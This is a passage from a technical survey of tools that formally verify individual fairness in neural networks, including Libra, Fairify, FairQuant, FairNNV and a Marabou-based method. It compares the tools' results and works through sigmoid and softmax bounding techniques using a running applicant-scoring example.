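Comparing the range of outputs for each group can overestimate the gap between similar applicants, because it ignores the constraint that they have the same score (x = x′). In the running example, the exact range of the logit is [−1, 2] for s = 0 and [−1, 1.6] for s = 1, which gives a largest possible gap of 2 − (−1) = 3. But that gap is between an applicant with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0. When both have the same score x, the gap is 4x up to x = 0.1 and 0.4 from there on. Better bounds on each group would not help, since the ranges are already exact.

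Leaving the tie out of the class query would be worse still. For any network that accepts some applicants and rejects others, the solver would return a qualified applicant from one group and an unqualified one from the other as a counterexample. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) similarly point out in *FairQuant* that if the user of a robustness verifier enlarges the ball to cover the whole input domain, the tool tries to prove that everybody gets the same decision.

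Even with tied inputs, the bound can be loose if the verifier relaxes each copy separately. At x = 0.5, the triangle relaxation from the first section allows h2 to be as low as 0 while h2′ is as high as 0.25, although both neurons compute the same function of the same input. The relaxed bound on the gap between the logits is therefore 0.9, while the true value is 0.4. Splitting at x = 0.5 fixes the state of both neurons in each half and restores the true value. A verifier could also directly bound the difference h2 − h2′, which is always zero here. Boetius and Leue point to research on interleaved encodings of the two copies and on "differential" verification as ways to improve on plain self-composition.

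Khedr and Shoukry deliberately drop the tie from a bound they use during training, which keeps the bound valid but makes it loose.

Whether the decisions match depends on where the two logits lie relative to zero, so even a tight bound on the gap between them is not enough to tell.

### Categories and more than two classes

Networks often receive a category such as occupation through one-hot encoding, with one input per occupation, set to 1 for the person's own occupation and 0 for the others. If the verifier lets each of these inputs vary freely between 0 and 1, it also covers people who are half teacher and half plumber, so a violation it finds may not apply to any real person. Khedr and Shoukry avoid this by running a separate query for each combination of categories, so that only the numerical attributes vary within a query.

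The number of combinations grows quickly. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) notes that 11 attributes with ten options each would produce 10^11 cases. The networks that Biswas and Rajan verify mostly avoid this problem because their inputs represent each category as a single whole number, for example 0 to 4 for race. This encoding orders the categories arbitrarily, but a verifier has to take the network's inputs as they are.

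When a protected attribute has more than two values, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network for each value and require all the copies to agree. For race coded 0 to 4, this takes one query with five copies, whereas pairwise checking would take ten queries with two copies each.

With more than two classes, the solver has to consider every way the two decisions could differ. In each case, the first person gets class i and the second gets a different class j, so z_i must be the largest logit in the first copy of the network and z_j′ the largest in the second. Ten classes give 90 such cases. Each still consists of linear inequalities, since softmax does not change the order of the logits.

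### Generating the pairs with another network

Boetius and Leue express the constraints themselves as small neural networks. The user sets their weights by hand, without training, so that the networks compute the required functions exactly.

The first auxiliary network generates the two people to compare. In the running example, it takes a single score x and outputs the pair (x, 0) and (x, 1), so both people always have the same score. To allow scores that differ by up to η, the network would take a second number τ between −η and η and output the scores x and x + τ, clipped to the permitted range.

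Each generated person then goes through a copy of the original network, and a second auxiliary network checks the answers. It outputs a number that is negative exactly when the property fails. For a yes/no decision, one such function is

max( min(z, z′), min(−z, −z′) )

If both logits are positive, the first part is positive, and if both are negative, the second is. If the signs differ, both parts are negative. ReLU neurons can compute the function, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. In the running example, the function's minimum is −0.2, at x = 0.30, so the network is unfair.

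The whole chain is one network with a box as its input set and a single output, and the verifier only has to prove that this output is never negative. Boetius and Leue prove that this is equivalent to the original property. A user can switch from fairness to another property of pairs, such as monotonicity (a higher score never leads to a worse decision), by changing the auxiliary networks without changing the verifier. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, but named α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts networks with arbitrary connections.

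### Dividing up the population: Libra

The query is easier to write than to answer because it covers everyone who might apply, and across so wide a domain most neurons can be either active or inactive. The dedicated fairness verifiers therefore all divide the domain into parts. They differ mainly in how they divide it and what they do with each part.

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) introduced Libra, an early tool of this kind. Libra uses abstract interpretation, which runs the network on whole sets of inputs and tracks sets guaranteed to contain every possible value. It needs no second copy of the network. It works out which inputs lead to yes and which to no, then removes the protected attribute from both sets and checks whether they overlap. In the running example, at every score above 0.25 some applicant gets a yes,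 and at every score up to 0.35 some applicant gets a no. The overlap, from 0.25 to 0.35, is exactly the set of scores at which the protected attribute decides the answer.

Computing these regions exactly requires going through the activation patterns, so Libra first runs a quick forward pass with intervals to reduce the work. The user sets U, the maximum number of neurons that may remain uncertain in a part, and L, the smallest width to which Libra may cut an attribute. Libra never cuts along the protected attribute, since that would separate the people it needs to compare.

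Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a credit network that reads an amount and an age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and has four hidden neurons. They set U = 2 and L = 0.25:

1. Over the whole domain all four neurons are uncertain, so Libra cuts the amount at 0.5.
2. The lower half has one uncertain neuron and is ready for exact analysis. The upper half has too many, so Libra cuts it at 0.75.
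3. The part from 0.5 to 0.75 is now ready. The part from 0.75 to 1 is not, and it has reached the minimum width, so Libra sets it aside.
4. An exact backward analysis of the remaining 75% finds that age affects the decision for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75.

The analysis finds 54% of the domain fair and 21% biased, and leaves 25% unexamined. A user can raise U or lower L and resume with the excluded part. The title calls the method "perfectly parallel" because the parts are independent, so separate processors can work on them. Urban and colleagues add that such a bias may be intended, and that their analysis does not address this question.

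Libra was a large advance on an earlier exact method for other fairness criteria, which had reportedly handled networks with only two hidden neurons. But Kim and colleagues report that Libra still takes several hours on multiple processors to analyze a network with 20 hidden neurons. They add that a later tool, DeepGemini, outperformed Libra but was evaluated only on networks with up to around 250 hidden neurons.

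### Shrinking the network: Fairify

Biswas and Rajan's Fairify applies an SMT solver to the two-copy query. They collected 25 networks, 16 of them from notebooks on Kaggle, a website where programmers share data and models. The networks were trained on three standard datasets. Bank Marketing records whether customers accepted an offer, German Credit contains ratings of borrowers, and Adult, drawn from US census data, records whether a person earns more than $50,000.

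As a baseline, the solver Z3 ran on the plain query for up to 30 hours per network and settled one of the 25 networks. Only dividing the domain into parts gave the same result, because the query for each part still contained the full network.

Removing neurons was the decisive step. Fairify cuts each wide attribute into ranges of a fixed size and combines them, which gives 510 parts for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. Within a part, many neurons can never become active. In the running example, if a part contains only scores below 0.4, h2 always outputs zero and Fairify can delete it from both copies. Fairify finds such neurons by interval arithmetic and then, where the intervals are too loose, by running the solver on one neuron at a time. The deletions are sound because the smaller network behaves identically throughout that part.

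On the Bank Marketing networks, this removed between 76% and 96% of the neurons on average. It removed only 11% to 29% on five narrow, mostly deeper Adult networks that Libra's developers built.

If Z3 still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and also deletes neurons that look inactive. This step is a heuristic, so any proof that follows applies to the pruned network and not to the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead. This limitation affects few of their results, since heuristic pruning settled 48 of the about 3,000 parts that Fairify examined.

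With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 networks and left six undecided. It found violations in three of those six when given twice the time and a domain divided into smaller parts. One violation is enough to refute fairness, so Fairify had to check only a little of the domain to reach these verdicts. It settled every part of the domain for three networks, but at most 5% of the parts for any Adult network.

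Biswas and Rajan argue that the answers for individual parts are useful even when the network fails. For one Bank Marketing network, Fairify proved 108 parts fair and found a violation in 27 others, so the developer knows where to look. They also tried queries in which two people count as similar even if they differ in one more attribute, such as marital status. A network that passes this stricter test also passes the ordinary one. Fairify found violations in more parts with the stricter test.

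### Measuring the fair share: FairQuant

A part of the input domain that contains a violation may still be fair to almost everyone in it. On a German Credit network with nine hidden neurons, Fairify found a violation in 194 of 201 parts and proved only 3% of the domain fair. Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, proved 58% of the same domain fair in seven seconds.

FairQuant never calls an SMT solver. For each part it runs bound propagation twice, once for each value of the protected attribute. It keeps the bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible, a method called symbolic interval analysis, which loses less than plain intervals do. It then compares the two results:

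- If both lower bounds are above zero, or both upper bounds are below zero, everyone in the part gets the same answer whichever group they belong to. The part is fair.
- If one group's logits are all positive and the other's are all negative, changing the protected attribute changes the answer for everyone. The part is unfair.
- Otherwise the part is undecided, and FairQuant cuts it in half.

The two runs are linked only by covering the same part of the domain. When that part is the whole domain, this is nearly the mistake of comparing separate ranges, but the link tightens as the parts shrink. FairQuant splits the domain along the attribute it estimates has the most influence on the output. It estimates influence by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to an attribute by the width of that attribute's range.

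In the running example, only the score can be cut. Each row below adds one cut of the undecided part. The rows leave out the score 0.25, where the logit for s = 0 is exactly zero.

| Cuts | Undecided scores | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
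| 4 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 87.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 0.34375 to 0.375 | 87.5% | 9.375% | 3.125% |

The figures approach the true shares, 90% fair and 10% unfair, from below. Kim and colleagues prove that both percentages are always minimums, and the undecided share covers whatever has not been proven fair or unfair.

With these percentages, a fairness test can permit a share of failures, as ε-weakened robustness does. Suppose a regulator accepts a network if the protected attribute changes the decision for less than a share ε of the domain. The network passes once the proved-fair share exceeds 1 − ε, and fails once the proved-unfair share reaches ε. In the running example, three cuts are enough to pass at ε = 0.15 and five are enough to fail at ε = 0.09. Unlike ε-weakened robustness, this test covers the whole domain instead of a ball around one input, and it doesn't require knowing the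 correct answer because it only checks whether two answers match.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on the same machine, with the same protected attributes and a limit of 30 minutes per network. They used Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks and trained seven more on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset:

| Dataset | Networks | Hidden neurons | Fairify: proved fair | Fairify: time | FairQuant: proved fair | FairQuant: undecided | FairQuant: time |
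|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 12–35 min | 84–96% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 4–33 min | 33–99.8% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 30–36 min | 19–91% | 9–81% | 1 s–8 min |
| COMPAS | 7 | 24–10,000 | 80% on one, 0% on six | 17 min or more | 97–98% | 0% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks, so none is strictly fair. Based on its percentages, 20 would pass if the permitted share were ε = 0.2. These are all the Bank Marketing and COMPAS networks, two from German Credit and three from Adult. The other 12 would remain unsettled rather than fail, because FairQuant did not prove any part unfair outside COMPAS, even on an Adult network where it found 71,012 separate violations.

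This is partly due to FairQuant's settings. Once it has halved a part 15 times, it tries up to ten random people there, and if it finds a violation, it stops cutting and leaves the part undecided. Deeper cuts would settle more. The boundary between fair and unfair inputs is also harder to locate when there are many attributes. In the running example, which has a single score, the boundary runs through one undecided part at a time, but with the 13 attributes of Adult it can run through a great many.

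FairQuant completely resolved a COMPAS network with 10,000 hidden neurons in under two minutes, but the input domain seems to be tiny. On all seven networks, the unfair share equals the number of violations times 0.16%, which is what a domain of 625 pairs would produce. If so, running the network on all 1,250 people would have given the same answer. The experiment shows that FairQuant can propagate bounds through a large network, but the Adult networks are a better test of whether it can search a large population.

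Kim and colleagues also built a two-copy network for α,β-CROWN. The verifier found violations within seconds but returned a single verdict for the whole domain rather than a percentage. They consider this a drawback, though a user could presumably get a percentage by dividing the domain and running the verifier on each part.

### Measuring it exactly

On small problems, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compute the exact share that FairQuant bounds. They fix the protected attribute at each of its values and compute the acceptance region, the set of all combinations of the other attributes' values that lead to a yes. For a ReLU network, this region is a collection of polytopes, shapes with flat sides. They then measure the volume that lies in one group's region but not in the other's. In the running example, the regions are the scores above 0.25 and those above 0.35, so the difference has length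 0.10.

This measure is called the volumetric symmetric difference. A second measure weights the volume by how common each kind of person is. If all scores in the running example were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, the outcome would depend on the protected attribute for half of the applicants instead of a tenth.

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues suggest using the unweighted volume as a substitute when the distribution of applicants is unknown. In 11 of their 16 trials, the same model was fairest by both measures. This is better than chance, but in the other five trials a developer relying on volume would have chosen a different model.

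The weighting matters for FairQuant and Libra too. By default, both treat every combination of attributes as equally common, but both could use another distribution. For one German Credit network, the domain contains more than 435 trillion combinations, while the dataset describes 1,000 people. Many of the combinations must be very rare or impossible. One pair that Fairify returned for an Adult network is two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A network that is "80% fair" over such a domain could be more or less fair than that to the people who apply.

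The exact method does not scale well. To apply the weights, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues lay a grid over the input space. With 11 continuous attributes and ten steps for each, the grid would have 10^11 cells.

### Checking one person at a time: NNV3

Another way to focus on plausible people is to start from real records. FairNNV, the fairness component of NNV3, takes one person from the data, lets the protected attribute vary, and computes the set of all outputs the network could produce. If the whole set falls in the person's original class, FairNNV certifies the network as fair for that person. It needs no product network because the original class is the reference point, as in local robustness.

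Tumlin and colleagues tested two networks trained on Adult, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and one with a single layer of 50. When only the protected attribute varied, FairNNV certified 89% of people on the first network and 87% on the second, in under a second each. They then let the other attributes vary as well, within a distance η:

| η | 16 + 8 neurons: certified | Seconds per person | 50 neurons: certified | Seconds per person |
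|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

Much of the decline as η grows may have little to do with the protected attribute. In the running example with evenly spread scores, FairNNV's test would certify 90% of people at η = 0 but only 70% at η = 0.10, because it fails anyone whose score is within 0.10 of a decision boundary. Even if the network ignored s and approved everyone above 0.25, 20% of people would still fail at η = 0.10. Plain global robustness has the same problem, but here it affects the results for individual people. Only the row for η = 0 isolates the effect of the protected attribute.

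Certificates for people in the data are also weak evidence of fairness to people outside it. Khedr and Shoukry tested this on several networks for the Adult dataset, which they had trained to be fair around the training data. They ran their verifier around the training data and over the whole domain, counting two people as similar if their numerical attributes were close. Two of the networks had no violations near the training data, but over the whole domain the verifier could certify only 66% of the category combinations for one and 57% for the other.

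### Comparing the percentages

The tools' results for ordinarily trained Adult networks range from 0% to 91% fair. Most of this spread could come from differences in what the percentages count. The running example shows how far apart the counts can be on a single network, assuming evenly spread scores and, for Fairify, ten parts of equal width:

| Tool | What the percentage counts | Adult networks: hidden neurons | Adult networks: proved fair | Running example |
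|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiFair | category combinations with no violation | 40 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Fairify | parts of a fixed size with no violation | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 80% |
| FairQuant | share of the domain by volume | 10–200 | 19–91% | up to 90% |
| FairNNV | people in the data | 24 and 50 | 87–89% | 90% |

CertiFair's measure is the strictest, since a single violation at one age or income fails the whole combination of categories. The running example has no categories apart from the protected attribute, so the whole domain forms a single part, and that part fails. For ordinarily trained networks on the other datasets, Khedr and Shoukry reported 15% for German Credit, 47% for COMPAS and 34% for Law School, a dataset of law students. CertiFair's underlying verifier, PeregriNN, is complete, so given enough time it finds a violation in every remaining combination instead of returning "unknown".

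The percentages can be hard to compare even within one study. When Khedr and Shoukry also allowed the numerical attributes to differ slightly, the certified share fell on three datasets but rose on Adult, from 1.8% to 6.4%. This stricter property cannot hold over more of the input space on the same network, so the two Adult runs presumably used different partitions or protected attributes.

Kim and colleagues' test of FairQuant against Fairify is the best comparison available because both tools were run with the same networks, machine, time limit and protected attributes. Fairify's fixed partition still puts it at a disadvantage, since its percentage would rise with smaller parts if it had time to check them. Biswas and Rajan's original Fairify results are not directly comparable with FairQuant's because they reported race for Adult and sex for German Credit, while Kim and colleagues used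 gender and age.

The remaining comparisons are weaker. Biswas and Rajan ran Fairify on five of Libra's networks, but they warn that the property, hardware and set-up all differed. Kim and colleagues left out CertiFair because it uses another definition of individual fairness, although that definition includes their own as a special case. Tumlin and colleagues compare FairNNV with no other fairness tool because, they say, the alternatives mainly target probabilistic or group fairness. Libra, which they cite, targets neither, but a direct comparison would still need a common measure, because Libra reports a share of the domain and FairNNV reports a share of the people in a dataset.

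## Bounding the sigmoid, softmax and other curved functions

Individual fairness with an output tolerance δ compares probabilities, so a verifier has to account for the sigmoid. The fairness queries in the previous section compared classes, which required only the order of the logits. In the running example, a logit gap of 0.4 between s = 0 and s = 1 becomes a probability gap of 0.0997 at x = 0.3 and 0.049 at x = 1.

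For a yes/no network there is a shortcut. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and symmetric around it, so two logits that differ by g give the largest difference in probability when they are g/2 and −g/2. That difference is

σ(g/2) − σ(−g/2) = tanh(g/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. An ordinary ReLU verifier can find the largest logit gap between two similar people, which in the example is 0.4 when η = 0. The shortcut then gives tanh(0.1) = 0.0997. This is the exact δ_max, because the pair at x = 0.3 really does have logits of 0.2 and −0.2.

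On other networks the shortcut can give a very loose bound. If the largest gap is between logits of 8 and 4, the shortcut allows the probabilities to differ by up to 0.76, but they actually differ by 0.018. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to account for the sigmoid's shape.

### Enclosing the sigmoid between straight lines

Benussi and colleagues enclose the sigmoid between two piecewise-linear bounds (chains of straight segments). They divide the range of the pre-activation at grid points chosen so that the curve bends in only one direction within each interval. Zero has to be a grid point because the sigmoid is convex (bending upwards) below zero and concave (bending downwards) above it. In a concave interval, the chord that joins the two ends of the curve is the lower bound, and the tangent at the midpoint is the upper bound. In a convex interval, the chord is the upper bound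 and the tangent is the lower bound.

The logits in the running example range from −1 to 2, so take grid points at −1, 0, 1 and 2. The segment from 0 to 1 is concave:

- The chord runs from 0.5 to 0.7311, so the lower bound is 0.5 + 0.2311z.
- The tangent at z = 0.5 is 0.6225 + 0.2350(z − 0.5), which runs from 0.5050 to 0.7400.

The chord is at most about 0.007 below the curve and the tangent at most 0.009 above it. The tangent for the next segment starts at 0.7430, so the two tangents don't meet at z = 1. Benussi and colleagues keep the higher of the two upper values at each grid point and the lower of the two lower values, then join them up:

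| z | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.2689 | 0.5050 | 0.7430 | 0.8921 |
| σ(z) | 0.2689 | 0.5000 | 0.7311 | 0.8808 |
| Lower bound | 0.2600 | 0.4950 | 0.7311 | 0.8808 |

To bound the unfairness, the verifier looks for the score at which the upper bound for one applicant exceeds the lower bound for the other by the most. With these three segments the answer is 0.106, so the verifier cannot prove fairness at δ = 0.1 even though the property holds. More segments help:

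| Equal segments from −1 to 2 | Largest gap the bounds allow |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.106 |
| 6 | 0.1007 |
| 12 | 0.10002 |
| 24 | 0.0997 |

Of these four grids, only the finest proves the property.

Benussi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the curve as the number of segments grows. For a chord over a segment of width Δ that starts at a, the error is at most

Δ · |slope of the chord − σ′(a)|

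where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The published formula has a plus sign in place of the minus. For the segment from 0 to 1 that would give a limit of 0.48 instead of 0.019, which is valid but useless. With the minus sign, the error shrinks roughly with the square of Δ, so doubling the number of segments cuts it to about a quarter.

The experiments use a grid of 32 points, with a reported maximum error of around 0.00001 between −5 and 5. This looks too small, because 32 chords over that range leave an error of about 0.0005 even with the best possible placement. The certificates are still sound because the solver uses the bounds themselves, not the error estimate.

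### The MILP constraints

A solver also has to know which segment applies. The encoding gives each grid point a_l a weight w_l between 0 and 1, and each segment a variable b_l that must be 0 or 1. If L_l and U_l are the lower and upper bounds at the grid point, a neuron with pre-activation a and output y satisfies:

Σ w_l = 1 and a = Σ w_l a_l

Σ b_l = 1 and b_l ≤ w_l + w_(l+1)

Σ w_l L_l ≤ y ≤ Σ w_l U_l

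The second line restricts all the weight to the two ends of one segment. For z = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 at grid point 0 and 0.2 at grid point 1. The third line then bounds y between 0.542 and 0.553, and the true value is 0.550. Without the second line, the solver could also write 0.2 as 60% of −1 plus 40% of 2, and y could be as low as 0.508.

The full programme has these constraints for every neuron in both copies of the network. It also requires the two people to be similar, and it maximises the difference between the two outputs. ReLU neurons can be encoded the same way without error, because ReLU is already made of straight segments.

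A MILP solver keeps an upper and a lower limit on the answer while it runs, so a user can stop it at any time and use the upper limit as a certificate that the network is individually fair for any δ at or above it. The certificate has to come from the solver's value, not from the real gap for the pair of people it returns, because that gap can be smaller than the true maximum. With three segments, for example, the solver returns applicants with a score of 0.5, whose real probabilities differ by 0.085. The true maximum is 0.0997, so certifying fairness at δ = 0.085 would be wrong. The solver's value of 0.106 also does not prove that the network fails at δ = 0.1. Proving that would require finding a pair whose outputs differ by more than 0.1 when the network is run on both people.

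### Encoding who counts as similar

The similarity constraint must also be linear. The per-attribute limits of John and colleagues are already linear, and Benussi and colleagues use them as their simplest metric, with the same η for every unprotected attribute.

The Mahalanobis distance needs more work. It has the form

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′))

where the matrix S determines how much each kind of difference counts. To learn S, Benussi and colleagues train a simple model to predict the protected attribute from the other attributes. The model's weights show which combinations of those attributes carry information about the protected one, and S ignores differences along these combinations. Suppose income and a neighbourhood score predict race equally strongly. Two people who differ by the same amount in both would then count as identical.

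The people within distance η of someone form an ellipsoid, which linear constraints can't describe exactly. Benussi and colleagues rotate the coordinates to line up with its axes and limit the difference along each axis to η/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of S for that axis. This replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest box around it. The box contains every similar pair, so the certificate is sound, but it also contains pairs that are not similar. With k limited axes, the corners of the box are at distance η√k, which could be about 6η for the 40 attributes of Adult. The full programme in the paper mistakenly prints η² where the derivation has η. Implementing it as printed with η = 0.2 would make the box five times too small and void the guarantee.

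In their third kind of metric, a separate neural network converts each person into a short list of numbers, and the metric compares the lists. This network goes into the programme the same way as the classifier. They tested one with ten neurons.

### How fair the certified networks were

Benussi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: Adult, German Credit, Credit and Crime. Credit records whether 30,000 people defaulted on payments. Crime contains 1,993 records for predicting rates of violent crime, and its protected attributes are the racial make-up of the population. The networks had 8 to 64 neurons and one to four layers, and none received the protected attributes as inputs. The solver had 180 seconds per query, and η ranged from 0.01 to 0.25.

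By η = 0.25, the certified bound was above 0.5 for every model. Benussi and colleagues take this to mean that similar people would get different decisions, and conclude that withholding the protected attributes is generally not enough. A real gap above 0.5 between two people's probabilities would put them in different classes, but the certified bound is only an upper limit on that gap. The sigmoid segments, the time limit and the box around the Mahalanobis ellipsoid can all inflate it. A bound above 0.5 therefore means that the method failed to rule out such a pair. Running the networks on the pairs the solver returned would show whether any of them has a gap that large.

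Even a real gap would not show that the network had learned a proxy for the protected attribute. If we remove s from the running example, so that z = 4x − 1 for scores up to 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.375 and 0.125 still get probabilities that differ by 0.245. They count as similar at η = 0.25, so δ_max is at least 0.245 even though the network uses only the score. As the permitted difference widens, the result depends more on how steeply the network's output changes with ordinary attributes.

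The bounds tended to fall as the networks got deeper. Benussi and colleagues suggest that a deep network depends less on the exact value of any one attribute. Deeper networks are usually harder to bound tightly, which would raise the bounds, so the fall is probably not an artefact of the method. Benussi and colleagues also certified networks for Crime with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each. The bound rose with the size of these networks, which they attribute to the time limit. On smaller networks, most of the improvement in the bound came within the first 200 seconds.

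### Softmax as a sigmoid

With more than two classes, the verifier has to bound softmax. Athavale and colleagues reduce this to the previous problem. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_i) gives

softmax_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_(j≠i) e^(z_j − z_i)) = σ(z_i − LSE)

where LSE, the log-sum-exp of the rival logits, is ln Σ_(j≠i) e^(z_j). It acts as a smooth version of the maximum. If m is the largest rival logit and there are n classes, LSE lies between m, when one rival dominates, and m + ln(n − 1), when all the rivals are equal. Therefore

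σ(z_i − m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax_i ≤ σ(z_i − m)

The main text of the paper mistakenly adds ln(n − 1) in the lower bound instead of subtracting it, but the proof in the appendix uses the correct sign. If three logits are equal, each class has a probability of 1/3. Subtracting ln 2 gives σ(−ln 2) = 1/3, which is exact, while adding it gives 2/3, which is too high to be a lower bound.

The distance between the two bounds is never more than

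(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

This bound is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. Athavale and colleagues then replace the sigmoid with 35 straight segments that are within 0.005 of it. Unlike the chords and tangents above, these segments cross the curve, so they add 0.01 (twice 0.005) to the total error. They implement the result in Marabou, a verifier that, like Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm. Marabou cannot express "if z is in this range, use this segment", so they select the segment with nested minimum and maximum functions.

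Athavale and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for confidence-based fairness. If the approximate network passes at κ minus the total error, and the approximate confidence is above one half, then the real network passes at κ. The theorem is nearly useless with ten classes, because proving the property at κ = 0.99 would require running the query at about 0.48, which is below one half. They therefore limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

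### A tighter limit for confident decisions

The limit of 0.5 for ten classes is a worst case over all levels of confidence. For confident decisions the error is much smaller. Suppose class i has true probability p. The rivals share the remaining 1 − p, so the largest of them has at most 1 − p. The lower bound treats all n − 1 rivals as if they were as large as that one, so it is at least

p / (p + (1 − p)(n − 1))

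At p = 0.99 with ten classes this is 0.917, so the error is at most 0.073.

| Classes | Worst error at any confidence | Lower bound at p = 0.99 | Lower bound at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.917 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.500 | 0.910 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.090 | 0.500 |

*(These figures leave out the error of the sigmoid segments.)*

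Ten classes are therefore manageable if κ is high. Even a hundred may be manageable at κ = 0.999, though few people may reach that threshold.

The upper bound leads to a simpler query. Any decision with true confidence above κ also satisfies σ(z_i − m) > κ, which is the same as

z_i − z_j > ln(κ/(1 − κ)) for every rival class j

These constraints are linear, so the verifier needs no sigmoid segments and no correction to κ. They extend the two-class logit threshold to any number of classes. With more than two classes, the test is sound but not exact, because it can produce false alarms in which the true confidence is below κ. The formula above limits how far below. At κ = 0.99 with ten classes, the true confidence in a false alarm is at least 0.917. The user can check whether an alarm is false by running the network on the pair.

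### What Marabou proved

The networks that Athavale and colleagues verified had at most 50 neurons. On German Credit, the proofs of fairness for gender and age took 10 and 11 seconds. On COMPAS, Marabou found each counterexample in under half a minute, but the proof for ethnicity at κ = 0.999 took 171 minutes. Athavale and colleagues also used binary search to find the lowest confidence at which a network is globally robust, which took 45 seconds for German Credit.

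The COMPAS network has three outputs, so the softmax error matters. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on one of Marabou's counterexamples, its confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is unfair at confidence levels below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but they leave the range in between undecided.

Their account of the proof is not quite consistent. They say that certifying 0.999 means running the query at 0.999 − 0.171 = 0.828. But a pair with a true confidence of 0.969 has a lower bound of at least 0.940, so a query at 0.828 would have returned that pair as a counterexample. The proof must have come from a different query. If Marabou checked the lower bound directly against 0.999, the tighter limit makes the result a proof for true confidence above 0.9995. If it used a formula that overestimates confidence, as the one with the plus sign does, the proof holds from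 0.999 as stated. The conclusion is much the same either way, apart from the error in the sigmoid segments, which at 0.005 is five times the distance between 0.999 and 1.

A more basic reason to be careful with the successful proofs is that the networks may give almost everyone the same answer. A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly fair and perfectly robust by these definitions. The German Credit network was right 71% of the time and the Adult network 77%, but always giving the more common answer would score 70% and 76% on the versions of the data that Benussi and colleagues describe. Athavale and colleagues proved the Adult network globally robust for confidence above 0.5 in under a minute, as I would expect if it hardly ever changed its answer. I would want to know how many people each network accepts before reading much into these proofs.

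### Better bounds on softmax

Much of the work on bounding softmax comes from robustness research on transformers, which use softmax to compute how much attention each part of the input receives. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of bounding it. Earlier verifiers split softmax into a sum of exponentials and its reciprocal, then replaced each step with straight lines, so the errors from the two steps multiplied. Wei and colleagues keep the curves where they bend in a direction that a convex optimiser can handle. They also try a different split, which takes the logarithm of softmax first and uses the log-sum-exp function.

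The difference is easy to see with two classes. Suppose the verifier knows only that the logits differ by between −2 and 2. When they are in fact equal, the true probability is 0.5, and the formulas give:

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Straight lines at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curves, exponential and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curves, log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

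Here, the straight-line upper bound is worse than a constant one. Wei and colleagues prove that their log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one. They can prove the same for the lower bound only when there are two classes.

Bound propagation needs linear bounds, so for large networks the method replaces the final curved bound with a tangent plane. This still works better than linearizing each step, because it introduces the error only once. On a medium-sized attention network for handwritten digits, the share of images certified at r = 0.02 rose from 30% to 72%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most about two percentage points.

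Wei and colleagues also bounded properties of the probabilities themselves, which is closer to what fairness requires. For groups of five networks that average their predictions, they bounded how bad the probability estimates could become when the input changes slightly. The curved bounds were somewhat tighter than straight-line bounds but took five to eight times as long to compute. These computations used a general-purpose solver, so a purpose-built one might remove some of the extra time.

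*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves one version of the problem exactly. An attention layer outputs an average of values weighted by the softmax of their scores, and the paper finds the largest possible average when each score can vary within its own interval. Raising a value's score pulls the average towards that value, so at the maximum, every value above the average has its highest score and every value below it has its lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the values and try each possible cut-off between the two groups. With n values, it checks about n candidates instead of all 2^n combinations of highest and lowest scores.

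Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that their bound is the tightest sound bound possible from the intervals alone, and report that it matches or beats branch and bound on attention models for small images with a fraction of the computation. The remaining weakness is that the intervals treat the scores as independent, as interval arithmetic did with h1 and h2 in the running example. In a fairness query, this would lose further precision, since the scores in the two copies of the network also depend on each other.

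### Splitting a curve

Branch and bound works especially well for ReLU because a split at zero leaves two straight pieces, whereas the pieces of a split sigmoid are still curved. Linear bounds fit each piece more tightly than they fit the whole curve, but the verifier may have to split again, and it isn't obvious where.

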